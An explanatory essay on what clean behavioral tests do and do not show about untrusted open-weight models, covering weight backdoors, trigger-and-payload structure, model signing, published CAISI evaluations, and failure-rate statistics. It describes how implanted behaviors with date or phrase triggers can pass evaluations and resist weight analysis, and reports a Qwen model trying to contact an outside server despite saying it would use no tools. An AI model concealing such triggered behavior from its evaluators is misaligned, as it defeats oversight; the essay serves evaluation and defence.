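# What a clean behavioral evaluation shows about untrusted model weights

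## Untrusted weights, implanted behaviors and clean results

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Governments, companies and researchers who want to use one often test it first by giving it tasks and counting the harmful outcomes. This is a behavioral evaluation, a test that judges a model only by what it outputs or does on chosen inputs. When nothing harmful turns up, people commonly take this to mean that the model seldom goes wrong by accident and that nobody sabotaged it.

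A natural failure is harmful or wrong behavior that nobody intended, such as a coding assistant deleting the wrong folder. In sabotage, someone who can influence training deliberately implants a harmful behavior. The publisher, the organization that trained the model and released its weights, has the most influence over training. Weights are "untrusted" when the downloader cannot take the publisher's honesty for granted.

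### What the download contains

A language model takes in text as a sequence of numbers, passes those numbers through one matrix after another, and outputs a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The entries of the matrices are the weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand, adjusting them in small steps until the outputs come close to what they want. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

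Someone who downloads a model's weights also gets the smaller files needed to run them and usually a model card, which is the publisher's own description of the model. They can then run the model without the publisher. They can also fine-tune it (train it further for a narrower purpose) or remove its safety controls, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out. The publisher usually doesn't release the training data or the record of what happened during training. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in open-weight agents, warns that the model card can misstate the training recipe.

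Someone reading ordinary source code can find the line that deletes files on a certain date, but a behavior in model weights has no such line because it depends on many numbers, each of which also contributes to many other behaviors. Google (2025) calls models "an uninspectable collection of weights", which is slightly too strong, since researchers can extract some information from the weights when they have a trusted version to compare them with. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models to misbehave whenever a secret phrase appeared. The method subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the suspect model's, then ranks some fifty thousand text fragments by how unusually strong the difference's effect is on each, using a few harmless fine-tunes as the baseline. In all 14 ordinary cases, the top-ranked fragment belonged to the secret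 phrase.

When Khilar trained models specifically to defeat the method, it recovered nothing, and the hidden behavior still worked every time. Even when the method found a trace of the phrase, it fell well short of finding the mechanism behind the misbehavior. After Khilar restored every weight that the method had read to its trusted value, the misbehavior still appeared on 97% of the prompts containing the phrase. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a similar gap in models that switched from English into French or German in response to fixed sequences. Internal features that detected the sequence did not necessarily control the switch.

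All this is harder with larger models. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a multi-year program on the problem, and its test teams built 19,264 models, roughly half with a backdoor. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets and significantly less well on large ones. The program's largest models had 9 billion parameters, about 1/300 as many as Kimi K3. A government that downloads a model trained from scratch by an untrusted publisher also lacks Khilar's starting point, a trusted base model to subtract.

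Better tools may detect more backdoors, but in at least one class of networks, some backdoors cannot be reliably detected. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that a trainer can plant a backdoor in these networks so that honest and backdoored models follow nearly the same probability distribution. Nobody can then reliably tell them apart, even with access to every weight and unlimited computing power. The class consists of feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions, so the theorem does not cover today's language models. The backdoor is also unusual in that it is a secret change to the input that leaves the output almost the same.

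### What a signature settles

Publishers can at least let users check that they have the right file. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the fingerprint. A digital signature ties that fingerprint to an identity. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that verification detects tampering after training and confirms that the user has the model its creators intended. IBM's *Signature verification* shows users how to check that their copy of an IBM model is complete and unaltered, then confirm that IBM's identity signed it.

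Signing a model's weights protects against someone who swaps them on a download site. *BadNets* (2017), an early study of backdoored neural networks, recommended that model repositories require signatures. But signing only protects against changes made afterward. Google says its own guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised. If the publisher planted something during training, the signature on the sabotaged file is still valid, but it shows only that this publisher released this file.

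The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that provenance checks alone do not detect a backdoor inserted by an authorized builder. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) likewise treats signing and behavioral auditing as answers to different questions. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) is working to add details such as training data sources to its model-signature format. That would commit the publisher to a statement about the data, but users would still have to trust that the statement is true.

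### Implanted behavior, trigger and payload

An implanted behavior, or backdoor, is a behavior that someone deliberately trained into a model and meant to stay hidden until a condition, called the trigger, is met. The payload is what the model does then. In Khilar's worked example, a model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. If the question begins with the trigger, "Quartz ledger:", the model instead responds with the payload, agreeing with whatever the user suggested. On questions without the trigger, a well-hidden backdoor does not change accuracy, which stays at about 88%.

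A short formula captures the structure. Write x for everything the model can read at a given moment, a for what it then outputs or does, and P(a | x) for the probability that it does a after reading x. Let H be a harmful policy, O an ordinary one, and T the trigger, a yes-or-no condition on the input:

P(a | x) = H(a | x) if T(x) = 1

P(a | x) = O(a | x) if T(x) = 0

The formula describes what the trained weights do as a whole, and no separate piece of code inside the model computes T. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes this behavior as "a conditional instruction" that the model has learned.

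*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) states the same two cases for whole agent systems. An agent is a model that can act through tools, for instance by running commands or sending email. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and permissions. In Matsuoka's version, T depends on the current input, the environment (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), the stored memory and the harness itself, so a hidden rule can sit in a memory file or a plugin while the weights stay untouched. Only a rule that the weights carry counts as a weight backdoor, and "implanted behavior" here means a weight backdoor. The implanter may be someone other than the publisher, such as a third party who poisoned the training data.

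With T defined this broadly, a trigger doesn't have to look like a password. Matsuoka's examples are two or three ordinary terms appearing together, a date, the name of a connected tool, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. *SilentCall* adds the user's region or account, and says that any condition the model can read from its context could be a trigger. The trigger space is the set of all conditions the publisher could have chosen. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Microsoft researchers recently demonstrated an altered agent that passed all its evaluations until the trigger appeared. They gave the turn of the year 2027 as a possible trigger, and had not seen the technique used outside the laboratory.

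Sabotage is defined by intention, which a model's output does not show. Reese and colleagues faced this problem throughout their program: when a network consistently misjudges one category of input, it may contain a backdoor or it may simply be badly trained. A dispute in October 2026 involved the same ambiguity. The Canadian company Cohere reported that one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models had tried to send a test string to a server in Beijing, although the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no external tools. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*, outside researchers replied that a model trained on exercises that routinely saved files to Alibaba's servers might pick up the habit unprompted. If that explanation is right, the upload attempt was a natural failure, but the same attempt would be sabotage if someone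 had deliberately trained it into the model as a concealed behavior.

### What makes a result clean

The running example from here on is a government agency that downloads an open-weight coding agent, tests it on 10,000 programming tasks and sees no harmful action.

For each task, the agency chose an input, ran the agent on it in certain surroundings, and recorded what the agent did. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, then labeled the record harmful or not. A clean result means that the grader flagged no record. It covers only those inputs, those surroundings and that grader, and changing any of them could reveal harmful behavior that the original test missed.

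Whether a trigger ever appears depends on the choice of inputs. According to *SilentCall*, benchmarks fail to catch its backdoor because they average over ordinary use.

A real counterpart of the agency's test shows how much a model's surroundings can affect its results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes its evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version, which stores each number at lower precision, because the publisher, Z.ai, seemed to serve that version to its own users. CAISI warns that running the same tests through Z.ai's service could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. On the mathematics benchmarks, leaving out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied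 lowered scores by 5–10%.

None of this suggests that CAISI did anything wrong. Any evaluator has to fix such details, and CAISI checked its installation by reproducing two of Z.ai's benchmark results. But a set-up can accidentally prevent a payload from appearing. A test that gives an agent no email tool cannot show what the agent would do with one, and Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat interface cannot certify it for use in a different harness. A model may also recognize that it is being tested.

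A clean result also depends on what the grader checks. CAISI used AI models to judge whether responses fully complied with malicious cyber requests, and its biology benchmark scored compliance and detail but not accuracy. Both measures are reasonable for their purposes. In the agency's case, a grader that checks for deleted files and unexpected network connections will pass a record in which the agent wrote working code with one exploitable flaw, so the result will be clean even though the flaw is in the record.

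### Four claims

People who cite a clean result may mean any of four claims, each going further beyond the agency's records than the last.

1. **No failure in these runs.** The grader flagged nothing in the 10,000 tasks. This is the observation itself, and it needs no inference.
2. **A low failure rate on the tested kind of input.** If the agency drew more tasks from the same pool and ran them the same way, few would end in harm. The claim needs a fair sample from the pool and a grader that recognizes harm when it occurs.
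3. **A low failure rate in a particular deployment.** Few tasks would end in harm in the office where the agent will actually work. Here the tested pool also has to resemble the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs the model meets in real use, and the tools and permissions have to match.
4. **No input that sets off a concealed behavior.** T(x) = 0 for every input the model could ever receive.

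The two claims about rates allow for rare exceptions, but the claim about concealed behavior allows for none. Suppose the trigger is a date in 2027, and the agency tests the agent in the autumn of 2026 with the real date shown in every task. T is then 0 on all 10,000 tasks, and it would still be 0 on ten million. The rate really is low on the tested kind of input. It is also low in the office until January 1, 2027, when the agent starts acting harmfully on the same sort of work it did properly the day before.

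An honest publisher with a careless training process can also release a coding agent that has no concealed behavior but often breaks things. Reliability and the absence of sabotage are separate properties, so even a long record of reliable work does not rule out sabotage.

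## What published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models tested

The agency in the running example could build on existing evaluations. Since September 2025 CAISI has published at least five evaluations of Chinese models, one of them jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They mostly measured how capable the models are and how easily other people can misuse them. Some of the results bear on how often a model fails by accident, and very few bear on sabotage.

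### The assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI dated its assessment July 8. CAISI said it aimed to assess the model's capabilities, security and safeguards and to compare it with earlier American and Chinese models. It hosted the model itself and added no filters, so the behavior it saw came from the weights.

The capability tests are the closest match to the agency's 10,000 programming tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 489 real problems from public code repositories, the model edits the code and CAISI counts how many test cases the edited code passes. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Natural failures include work that is merely wrong, so these scores give some indication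 of the failure rate on the tested kind of input, and by that measure GLM-5.2 fails often.

Coding benchmarks graded by test cases show much less about harm than about whether code works, because working code with an exploitable flaw gets full marks unless a test happens to check for that flaw.

CAISI's safeguard tests measured what GLM-5.2 would help a malicious user do. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious requests, on topics such as developing exploits and evading security software, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with and without the jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten agent tasks that asked it to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working exploit. CAISI concluded that the safeguards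 do not fully prevent help with cyberattacks when the request isn't framed as malicious.

The 30 requests do not test whether the model would harm the person running it. An office that hosts its own coding agent and trusts its staff has much more to fear from an agent that writes exploits unasked than from one that writes them on request. At most, the refusals are evidence of how the model treats similar requests, and 30 is too few to establish that failures are rare even among those.

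### Tests of hijacking

The hijacking tests look more like a search for sabotage. CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone inserts malicious instructions into data that an agent may read, such as an email, a website or a code repository. For example, an attacker hijacks the agency's coding agent if the agent opens a downloaded repository and obeys the attacker's comment telling it to send the office's passwords to an outside address.

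CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated workspace of invented emails, calendar entries and documents, with attacks hidden in them. It used 31 attack texts from public sources, three hiding places, and four malicious tasks that the attacks tried to make the agent carry out. For each pairing of task and hiding place, CAISI used a separate set of scenarios to find the text that worked best against the model, then used that text in the real test. This procedure is fairly demanding, since real attackers also reuse what works, but no public attack succeeded.

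CAISI also ran an automated system that kept writing new attacks tailored to each model. It tested only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, in five independent runs. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The score of zero therefore applies only to the public attacks, and overall, CAISI judges only that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models.

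NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes CAISI's September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American models. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that the older R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

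These results measure failure rates under the kinds of attack tested. Applying GLM-5.2's zero failure rate to a real office requires an assumption about the attackers, and the assumption that they will use only the 31 published texts is weak. Published attacks are also the easiest ones for a model's publisher to train it to resist.

### Why resistance to hijacking says little about sabotage

A hijacking test gives the model inputs that contain an outsider's instruction and checks whether the model obeys it. If none of those inputs satisfies the trigger condition T, the model never follows the harmful policy H, and the score measures only the ordinary policy O.

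A hijacker has to spell out the harmful act in the text, because the text is all they control. The publisher controls the training, so it can put the harmful act into the weights in advance. The condition that triggers the act then doesn't need to contain an instruction or anything else that looks suspicious, and can be as simple as a date.

A publisher could train a coding agent to ignore all instructions it finds in files, and also to write an exploitable flaw into its code from January 1, 2027. In 2026, all 31 public attacks would fail against it. The publisher might well want that combination, since a model that any stranger can hijack attracts bad press and fewer downloads. DeepSeek's poor scores can be explained without sabotage, because a model that nobody carefully trained to tell its user's instructions from a stranger's will tend to follow both. So a good hijacking score is about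 as likely from a saboteur as from an honest publisher, and a bad one may mean only that the publisher was careless.

An implanted behavior can work through hijacking. A publisher could train a model to obey outsiders' instructions only when they come with a secret phrase. Public attack texts would not contain the phrase, and CAISI's automated attacker would probably not find it either. That kind of search builds on the attempts that came closest to working, but if the model ignores everything except the exact phrase, no failed attempt comes closer than any other.

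A good score is evidence against one kind of sabotage. A publisher that wanted access it could later deny might leave the model easy to hijack, then use the same attacks as everyone else. GLM-5.2's results make this less plausible for that model.

These tests might miss a payload even if it were triggered. CAISI says the grader checks whether the agent was hijacked, including whether it carried out all or part of the attacker's task. If an implanted behavior made the agent do something unrelated to that task during a run, such as altering a document nobody had mentioned, the scoring CAISI describes would not detect it.

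### Censorship shows when someone asks

CAISI has found one kind of conditional behavior in Chinese weights that the publishers probably intended. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes the test in the DeepSeek evaluation as 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. According to NIST, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Ticong reports that in one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. Ticong reasons that the pattern seems to come from the model itself and not from an outside filter, because the evaluators ran the weights locally.

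The effect of language was stronger in Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI found that it agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so these figures cannot be compared with those in the DeepSeek report. The language of the question works rather like a trigger, so someone who tested the model only in Spanish would have seen almost no censorship and might have concluded that there was none.

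CAISI found the censorship without any special method. The evaluators knew which subjects to ask about, because the Chinese government's sensitivities are public, and they knew what a censored answer looks like. The publishers also had no reason to hide the censorship, because Chinese law requires a model's outputs and training data to reflect "Core Socialist Values", as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) notes. One direct question can be enough to reveal it. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that when researchers asked one of DeepSeek's open models about Uyghur detention camps, it claimed there was no evidence of them.

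A tester looking for sabotage doesn't know what condition triggers it, because the publisher chose the condition and kept it secret. The tester may also fail to recognize the payload, which may be a line of code that looks like any other. CAISI's discovery of censorship therefore doesn't show that it would have caught a backdoor. The findings do show that ordinary training can leave a model with behavior that depends on the subject and language of the question, and that this behavior persists when someone else downloads and runs the weights.

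CAISI's results are little help in estimating how often the models would fail in deployment. CAISI picked the questions because they were politically sensitive, and an office that uses a model for coding will rarely ask any of them.

### Cyber capability and Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most recent of the published evaluations and the narrowest, covering only the model's skill at cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI published it on July 23, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the source of the ten exploit tasks in the GLM-5.2 assessment, where GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average.

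UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators warn that the network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with an attack path. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

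In these tests, evaluators ask the model to break into a simulated network, so a model that succeeds is following instructions. Its score indicates how much damage someone could do with its help. UK AISI examined a similar question in its July report on open-weight models, summarized by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. The report warned that defenders have a short time to prepare before today's best cyber capabilities may become available without the safeguards that closed models carry. Governments have good reason to care about this risk, but these results don't support any of the claims about harm to the model's own user, whether accidental or deliberate.

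The Kimi K3 assessment was published before Moonshot AI released the weights, and the evaluators ran only a selection of tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They do not say who hosted the model. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the weights came out afterward. Anyone who applies the July results to the released weights is assuming that they are the same model the evaluators tested. They probably are, but a cautious agency would want to check, for instance by rerunning some of the tests on its own copy.

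CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, also measured capability, along with cost. CAISI (2026) found the model about eight months behind the leading American models, compared with about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, which makes it harder for a publisher to prepare a model for the test. This helps prevent inflated scores but does not help detect an implanted behavior, which won't appear on any benchmark, public or private, if its trigger is absent.

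### What CAISI's mandate covers

CAISI's instructions include backdoors. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the US government told CAISI to work with national security agencies on the security risks of using adversaries' AI systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior". In a separate item, it told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. When NIST summarized the mandate in its DeepSeek announcement two months later, it mentioned security vulnerabilities and foreign influence but not backdoors. The center has since changed its name, but its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" among the things it will assess.

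The published evaluations compare with that mandate as follows.

| Model and date of publication | Capability | Hijacking | Refusals and jailbreaks | Political narratives | Implanted behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes | none among the announced findings |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | yes | no | no | no | no |
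| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with UK AISI) | cyber only | no | noted during the cyber tests | no | no |

A test for implanted behavior would keep the task the same, vary something the publisher might have chosen as a trigger, such as the date, the user's employer or the name of a connected tool, and check whether the model's behavior changes. It might also examine the weights directly. CAISI made a similar comparison by asking the same political questions in four languages, but it scored the answers only for censorship. Booz Allen Hamilton, a private company, ran the closest equivalent for code. It varied who the user appeared to be and, according to Help Net Security, says its evidence is not enough to show backdoors.

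CAISI doesn't claim to have looked for implants in any of these evaluations, so readers are at fault if they take a good security score to mean that a model has none. CAISI may also have had practical reasons not to look. The IARPA program described earlier found that backdoor detection methods work significantly less well on large models, and CAISI is a small office. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

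More published results are unlikely soon. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, complained to the Commerce Secretary in August that CAISI no longer published its findings on how Chinese models manipulate their outputs. The last results on political narratives in the table date from December 2025, which supports his complaint. By November, according to the Associated Press, the center had stopped publishing research and had no permanent leader. It's also unclear how the earlier reports have affected government decisions. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found no public record of how agencies use them when they buy AI systems.

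CAISI may have tested for backdoors and kept the results secret. Of the Action Plan's two instructions, only the one on censorship mentions publishing, and work done with national security agencies often stays classified. A US agency that wants to run GLM-5.2 can ask whether such results exist, but a company or a foreign government has only the published evaluations, which contain no test for implanted behavior that it can rely on.

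## What zero failures show about ordinary reliability

The agency's 10,000 harmless runs put an upper limit on the rate of natural failures for the kind of input tested. This limit also applies to the office's work if the tests resemble it.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the agent does something harmful on a task the agency picks at random from its pool. The agent gets through one task without harm with probability 1 − p. If the runs don't influence one another, it gets through n tasks without harm with probability (1 − p)^n. This holds even if some tasks are riskier than others, because p is the average over the pool.

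Any p below 1 could produce a clean run, but a high p would make one very lucky. Statisticians usually rule out every p that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest p that remains solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

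| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on p | Failures a day at that limit, with a million requests a day | Failures a day at that limit, with 200 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 0.06 (one in 17 days) |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 0.0002 (one in 5,000 days) |

Even if GLM-5.2 had refused all 30 of CAISI's openly malicious requests, its true compliance rate could still have been nearly one in ten. The agency's 10,000 runs put a much lower limit on the failure rate. That may well be enough for an office that gives the agent 200 tasks a day, depending on how serious a failure would be, but a service that handles a million requests a day could still see 300 failures. To lower the limit to one in a million, the agency would need about 3 million runs without a failure.

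These figures are upper limits, so the actual number of failures may be far below 300 a day. A model that fails once in a billion tasks would almost certainly have produced the same clean result. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% changes the 3 in the formula to 4.6, which requires about 50% more tests for the same limit, but making the limit ten times lower requires ten times as many tests.

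### What a prior adds

The 95% describes the testing procedure. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 0.03%, although most readers will take it that way. That claim would need a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of p before the test.

Suppose the agency starts by treating every p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies this uniform prior by the probability of the clean run, (1 − p)^n, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. The probability that p is below some value u then comes to

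1 − (1 − u)^(n + 1)

Setting this to 0.95 gives the earlier equation with one extra trial, so the limit is again 0.03%. This time the agency may say it is 95% sure.

The Bayesian version also gives an expected failure rate of 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs, and a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m tasks will all be harmless. After 10,000 clean runs, the expected rate is about one failure in 10,000 tasks. The chance that the next 10,000 tasks will all be harmless is about 50%, and for the next million it is about 1%.

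The uniform prior poorly describes what anybody believes about coding agents. It assigns a 50% chance that the agent does harm on more than half its tasks, and only a one-in-a-million chance that p is below one in a million. A more optimistic prior can greatly lower the limit. A prior proportional to (1 − p)^k has the same effect as k clean trials run beforehand. With k = 90,000, the agency's limit falls from 0.03% to 0.003%, but nine-tenths of the support for that figure comes from the prior rather than the tests.

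That may be reasonable if the agency has records of a very similar model completing 90,000 similar tasks. It would be much harder to justify based on the publisher's model card. A prior can also raise the limit. An agency that has seen other coding agents delete the wrong files once in every two thousand tasks could reasonably arrive at a limit above 0.03%.

### Lessons from safety-critical software

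Engineers who build aircraft and reactor controls faced the same statistical problem decades ago, with far stricter targets. One requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

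Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long it would take to confirm such a figure by testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are there from the start, and failures look random only because the inputs vary. Their model is therefore the one above, in which n inputs produce at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years, and they note that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

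Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could show that a program meets the reliability target sooner by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to under 0.08% as testers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those rates and extended it. By that estimate, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

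Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed. The remaining bugs rarely cause failures, so fixing each one improves the program only slightly. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

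The agency's task is easier in one respect. Butler and Finelli found that testing can establish even extreme reliability when a system receives few inputs in real use and testers can run those inputs quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for the billion-mission target. An office agent with 200 tasks a day is slow by this standard, and the agency can run thousands of copies in parallel. But someone or something must also judge whether each outcome was correct, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than the run.

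Cheaper computing has since shifted the problem toward that judgment. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that fast computers now make very extensive simulated testing feasible, so the harness and the oracle, which decides whether an output is right, become larger sources of doubt than the number of tests. They also say that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. They reject the common reading of their earlier paper as setting that limit at one in 10,000 or 100,000, since it set no such number.

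According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while recognizing that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing alone can't support the claim, engineers have to add other evidence, such as how carefully a team built the system. Bayesian methods let them add it through the prior, which raises the problem of the 90,000 imaginary trials again. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) accepts that expert judgment will continue to play a part, because claims about safety are rarely certain. Experts can seldom defend a complete prior, so conservative Bayesian inference uses only the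 part they can defend and fills in the rest in the least favorable way.

Suppose the agency's engineers are 90% sure that the failure rate p is below one in a million but don't say how the remaining 10% of probability is distributed. In the worst case, all of it is on an agent that fails every time, so the expected failure rate before any testing is about 10%.

After 10,000 clean runs, that reading is impossible, because an agent that always fails can't pass even one test. The worst reading still consistent with the results puts the 10% near a failure rate of one in 10,000, at which all 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of being clean. The expected failure rate then falls to roughly five in a million. At a million requests a day, that is about five failures a day, compared with about 100 under the uniform prior.

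The engineers need not become more confident in their original claim. If their only remaining doubt is that p might be just above one in a million, zero failures in 10,000 runs is almost as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so they stay 90% sure. The runs are good evidence against high failure rates, but almost no evidence about whether a very low rate is slightly above or below the target.

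Littlewood and Strigini suggest that evidence of good development practice bears on a different question, whether a program is completely free of faults. Freedom from faults is a sensible hope for a reactor shutdown system with a few lines of code, but that hope doesn't transfer well to a language model, which picks each fragment of text at random according to a set of probabilities. Even a well-trained model usually gives harmful outputs some small probability, and researchers have tried to use those probabilities to learn more from each test.

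### Forecasting from a small test

An ordinary test records only whether each output was harmful, so a query with a 1% chance of producing a harmful output will usually pass, as will one with a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure what they call a query's elicitation probability, the probability that a single output sampled from the model for that query shows the behavior in question.

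Most of the danger in a large deployment tends to come from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The riskiest of 100 random queries is typically near the top 1% of all queries, and the riskiest of 100,000 is near the top 0.001%. A small test shows how high elicitation probabilities are at the top 1%, and the method of Jones and colleagues uses that result to forecast how high they are at the top 0.001%, in four steps.

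1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line through the ten points.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score found there back to a probability.

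The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that these scores follow the Gumbel distribution, which makes the plot nearly straight at the high end.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries scores −2.5, an elicitation probability of about five in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 scores −2, or about 0.06%. Someone who sampled each of those queries once would very probably have seen no failures. But the score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries. If the line continues, the worst of 10,000 queries would fail 1% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 nearly 7% of the time.

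To test the method, Jones and colleagues wrote a program that generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, all designed to get harmful information out of a model. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of as many as 90,000 queries would be, for two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base versions. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

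Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Still, 34% is high for an agency that wants a safety margin.

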